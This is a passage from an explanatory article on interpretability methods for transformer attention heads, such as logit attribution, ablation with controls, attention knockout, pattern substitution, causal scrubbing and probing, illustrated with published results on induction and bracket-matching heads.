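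The output is (0.2, 0), which comes entirely from the token with the lowest attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a version that compares each token's contribution with the combined output of all the heads in the layer, which shows how much the head matters relative to the others.

Using this version in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5% of the variation in contribution weights. Excluding the first token raised the figure to 45%. Multiplying attention by the vector's relative length raised it further to 58%, and multiplying by the vector's alignment with the output instead raised it to 83%. Attention therefore predicts contribution fairly well among ordinary tokens but very poorly for an attention sink.

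One experiment tested whether contribution weights reflect importance by setting the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. Ranking tokens by contribution weight led to the most damage in all four models, and ranking them by raw attention led to the least. The main comparison left out attention sinks because removing them does disproportionate damage.

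That damage complicates the two-token example. The start token's value vectors are small, but predictions got steadily worse as Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank them towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors tend to point away from other tokens' value vectors, and the researchers suggest that they offset the drift caused by many small attention weights. A negligible contribution in one row of one head may add up over hundreds of heads.

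### Copying scores and logit attribution

Contribution weights show what makes up a head's output, but not whether that output makes the model more likely to predict the attended token, as an induction head's output should. A language model computes an output logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns these logits into probabilities with a softmax. A copying score measures whether attending to a token raises that token's logit more than it raises other tokens' logits.

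One test of whether a head copies tokens uses only the model's weights. It multiplies a token's initial vector by the head's value and output matrices, and then by the matrix that produces the output logits. The result is one number per vocabulary token, and for a copying head the original token's number should be among the highest. The test doesn't use the attention pattern, so it complements a match score well. It is less reliable in later layers, where the vector at a position contains much more than the token's initial vector.

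Crosbie and Shutova chose their induction heads by prefix matching alone, citing earlier evidence that less relevant heads tend to copy strongly. This evidence is a good reason not to select heads by copying alone. But attention isn't enough either, because Olsson and colleagues found heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores.

Logit attribution asks what a head did on a particular text. The vector that produces the output logits is a sum of the initial vector and every layer's output, so each head's direct share of token t's logit is

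$$\frac{o_i \cdot u_t}{s}$$

where $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute that logit. The model normalises the sum before this step, and s is the scale it divides by, held at its value from the original run. (Some models also subtract the mean or multiply by learned constants, which the calculation has to include.) If a head adds 2 to the logit of B and nothing to the others, it multiplies the odds of B against any other token by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

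Logit attribution measures only a head's direct effect on the output. A perfect previous-token head may score near zero because it affects the output through the keys of a later induction head. A low value is therefore evidence against a head's hypothesised role only if that role is to act on the output directly, as a copying head does.

### Ablation with random heads as a control

Ablation tests whether the model needs a head, whether the head affects the output directly or through later layers. Xu set the outputs of six heads to zero in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, then measured accuracy on the induction test. For comparison, Xu removed the same number of random heads from each of those layers, and then every head in them.

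| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Six selected heads | 0.85% |
| Random heads from the same layers | 10.6% |
| All heads in those layers | 0% |

The control matters because removing any six heads from these layers does some harm. Removing the selected heads caused a drop of 15.3 percentage points, about 2.8 times the 5.5-point drop from removing the random ones. Xu gives the ratio as about four, which doesn't fit these figures. The control also used only one random set of heads.

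Xu selected the six heads because their outputs were unusually varied, not because they matched the induction pattern. Three turned out to be induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 10 points. The other three were previous-token heads, and removing any one of those lowered it by at most 1 point. These single-head results are therefore better evidence for the induction pattern than the headline fall from 16.1% to 0.85%.

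Previous-token heads may still be important despite these results. The standard induction circuit needs one, but Xu found nine among the 30 heads examined in this model, so the others may compensate when one is removed. Removing all nine together, with random heads as a control, would be a fairer test.

### When ablation gives the wrong answer

Removing heads one at a time often understates their importance. In the seed 42 run of Xu's secret-code model, the four first-layer heads that attend to the code gave these results:

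| Head removed | Attention to the code | Accuracy afterwards | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.3% | – |
| Head 3 | 0.146 | 83.1% | 1.2 |
| Head 6 | 0.139 | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Head 14 | 0.228 | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Head 15 | 0.268 | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | – | 15.1% | 69.2 |

The four separate drops in accuracy add up to 36.6 points, about half of the drop from removing the heads together. Anyone who tested only head 3 would probably have dismissed it. The table also shows that a head's attention to the code is only loosely related to its importance. Head 15 puts less than twice as much attention on the code as head 3, but removing head 15 lowers accuracy about twenty times as much.

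Backup heads, which do little until another head stops working, can hide a head's role more completely. Wang and colleagues found some in GPT-2 small, in the circuit that completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Suppose the main head adds 3 to the logit of the right name, and a backup head adds 2.5 when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head then lowers the logit by only 0.5. Logit attribution on the intact model would give the full 3, so a large attribution with a small ablation effect is a reason to look for backups and ablate them together with the main head.

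Ablation can also make an irrelevant head look important. When Xu removed all 16 heads in the first layer of the secret-code model, accuracy on the code fell to 12.9%, but the loss on ordinary text also rose from 1.71 to 3.96, so the model had become much worse in general. Removing only the four code heads raised the loss to 1.82. Removing four other heads from the same layer raised it to 1.80 and left accuracy on the code at 84.7%. This control is convincing because it does similar general damage without affecting the task.

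The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. A head may add roughly the same vector to every token, and later layers may come to depend on that constant. If one number in the head's output is always between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, here about 5, which removes the information specific to the text and keeps the constant. The average can also be unrealistic if the head's outputs form two separate groups and it falls between them. Using the head's output from a different text avoids that problem.

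### Blocking the pattern without removing the head

Ablating a head removes everything it does, including anything unrelated to the hypothesis. Attention knockout is more specific. It sets the scores for chosen key positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so the head can't attend to them but otherwise works as usual.

Crosbie and Shutova compared both methods on tasks the model has to learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, the model decides whether a four-letter sequence repeats two letters, as in Q A Q A. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would get about 50%. Crosbie and Shutova removed heads by mean ablation and averaged the random control over three choices of heads from the same layers.

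| Intervention | Llama-3-8B, 1% of heads | Llama-3-8B, 3% | InternLM2-20B, 1% | InternLM2-20B, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Remove the top prefix-matching heads | 59.7% | 51.5% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Block only their induction attention | 65.3% | 58.7% | 72.1% | 61.2% |
| Remove random heads | 85.9% | 79.7% | 86.9% | 84.1% |

In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern caused more than 80% as much damage as removing the heads. This is much better evidence for the pattern than the ablation alone, because removing the heads would also cause damage if they did something else useful. The blocked positions were labels, colons and line breaks that had followed similar tokens, so the result supports a looser kind of matching than exact induction.

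In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in 3% of the heads did more harm than removing those heads by mean ablation. Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the pattern. Another likely reason is that the softmax shifts the blocked weight to other tokens, so the head moves the wrong information, while mean ablation replaces its output with something neutral.

Blocking random positions in the same heads would help separate these explanations. Sharma and colleagues used that control in their bracket models. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the correct opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random position reduced it by only 1.4.

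### Replacing the learned attention with the target

Ablation and knockout test whether the model needs a head or a pattern, but not whether the target pattern is enough. The direct test is to overwrite the learned attention with the target matrix, leave all other weights alone and measure the loss. If the loss barely changes, the differences between the learned attention and the target don't matter much.

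Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, set the attention weights by hand in three 12-layer transformers that had one head per layer. The models had learned to follow chains of three steps, such as A to B, B to C and C to D. In each model, four heads appeared to perform this task. Muşat gave each of them a weight of 1 on the position it was supposed to attend to and 0 elsewhere, and made the other eight attend either uniformly or only to the current token.

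| Attention | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Learned | below 0.01 |
| Target pattern in every head | below 0.05 |
| Target pattern, with one further path removed | 0.17 to 0.89 |
| Target pattern, with uniform attention in the first working head | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The numbers the model has to output have a variance of 1, so always answering zero would give an error of about 1. An error below 0.05 therefore means the target patterns preserve nearly all of the performance. In a 24-layer model trained on four-step chains, the error rose from 0.031 to 0.045.

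The last row of the table looks odd because the rest of the circuit should fail without the first working head, a previous-token head. The substitution explains the result. The head supplies information that later heads use to locate their targets, and they no longer need that information once their attention is fixed. Muşat similarly concludes that the head enables later steps instead of contributing directly to the output. Replacing every head at once therefore hides the role of any head that guides the others. Restoring the learned attention in the later layers while keeping the first head uniform would reveal that role.

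Replacing a head's attention with the hypothesised pattern needs more care in language models. The hypothesis has no target for many rows, so those rows should keep their learned weights. The weight on attention sinks, such as the start token, also has to stay. If a head puts 0.6 on its target and 0.4 on the start token, moving all the weight to the target makes the information it copies two-thirds stronger. Keeping the 0.4 on the start token tests the hypothesis without changing that strength.

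Making the head attend to random positions is a useful control here as well. If performance doesn't drop, the head's attention pattern wasn't important for the task.

### Causal scrubbing

Even a successful substitution doesn't show how the model computes where to attend. Causal scrubbing tests that part of the hypothesis. The researcher states which activations (the vectors inside the model) matter for a prediction and which are interchangeable. The method then replaces every activation with one that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, taken from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the predictions should hardly change.

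Researchers applied this to two induction heads in a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward networks. The simple story makes three claims about these heads:

- The values contain only the attended token's own initial vector.
- The queries contain only the current token's initial vector.
- The keys contain only what the previous-token head wrote.

To test the claim about queries, they kept the current token's initial vector and replaced every other input to the queries with its value from an unrelated text. They tested the other two claims the same way, then all three together.

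They scored each hypothesis by how much of the heads' benefit survived. On a selection of tokens after which induction is often useful, the model's loss was 0.160. With the induction heads running on an unrelated text, it was 0.213. The score is therefore

$$\frac{0.213 - \text{loss after scrubbing}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

The simple story scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised it several times:

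| What the hypothesis allows | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Also the full behaviour of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |

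The simple hypothesis was nearly right about the values and least accurate about the queries. Including the last three tokens in the hypothesis helped, probably because these heads, like those in Mistral-7B, respond more strongly to longer matches. Some first-layer heads also attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which affects the induction heads' queries.

The previous-token head also had exceptions. In "I've", it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". This would lower a previous-token score only slightly, but it measurably affected the induction heads. A final version of the hypothesis described some of these exceptions with a simple rule and scored 89%.

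That version is arguably better than the one with 91%, because it is more specific about what the first-layer heads do. Testing a vague hypothesis replaces few activations, so it can't hurt the model's performance much, and a hypothesis that replaced none would score 100%. Scores are therefore comparable only between hypotheses that are about equally specific. The percentages also depend on the chosen tokens, and they aren't true fractions, since a bad hypothesis can score below zero and another can exceed 100% by chance.

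A score of 35% means that the textbook wiring was incomplete, not that the heads weren't induction heads. No attention matrix could have revealed this. Gibson and colleagues found a similar gap by replacing the information on one connection at a time with its average. Their Markov-chain models had the expected previous-state and induction patterns, but the information for the induction head's queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first layer's feed-forward network, which an induction head doesn't need.

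### Information that is present but not used

Researchers often support a claim about a circuit by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the transformer's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about that quantity. Sharma and colleagues tested whether their bracket models used this information.

The probes could recover how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure (the distance). In the harder tasks, the correlation between the true depth and the probe's estimate was 0.67. But removing the directions that encoded depth didn't reduce accuracy, and removing the main directions for distance had almost no effect, whereas the attention knockout had a much larger one.

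In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that the second layer's attention was the step that mattered. They corrupted the input, then restored the original activations at one point in the model. Restoring them just before that attention step didn't help, but restoring them just after it, at the closing bracket, recovered every answer.

They found the same contrast in a small model trained to match a verb to its subject despite distracting nouns between them. A probe could read the number of distracting nouns on familiar kinds of sentence but failed on new ones. Blocking the verb's attention to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The model from the fourth run presumably solved the task another way.

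However, when Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. The first intervention may have missed this because an ablation can only reveal uses that come after it. They describe probing the "layer-2 residual stream" but number the layers 0 and 1, so they may have removed the directions after the attention had already used them.
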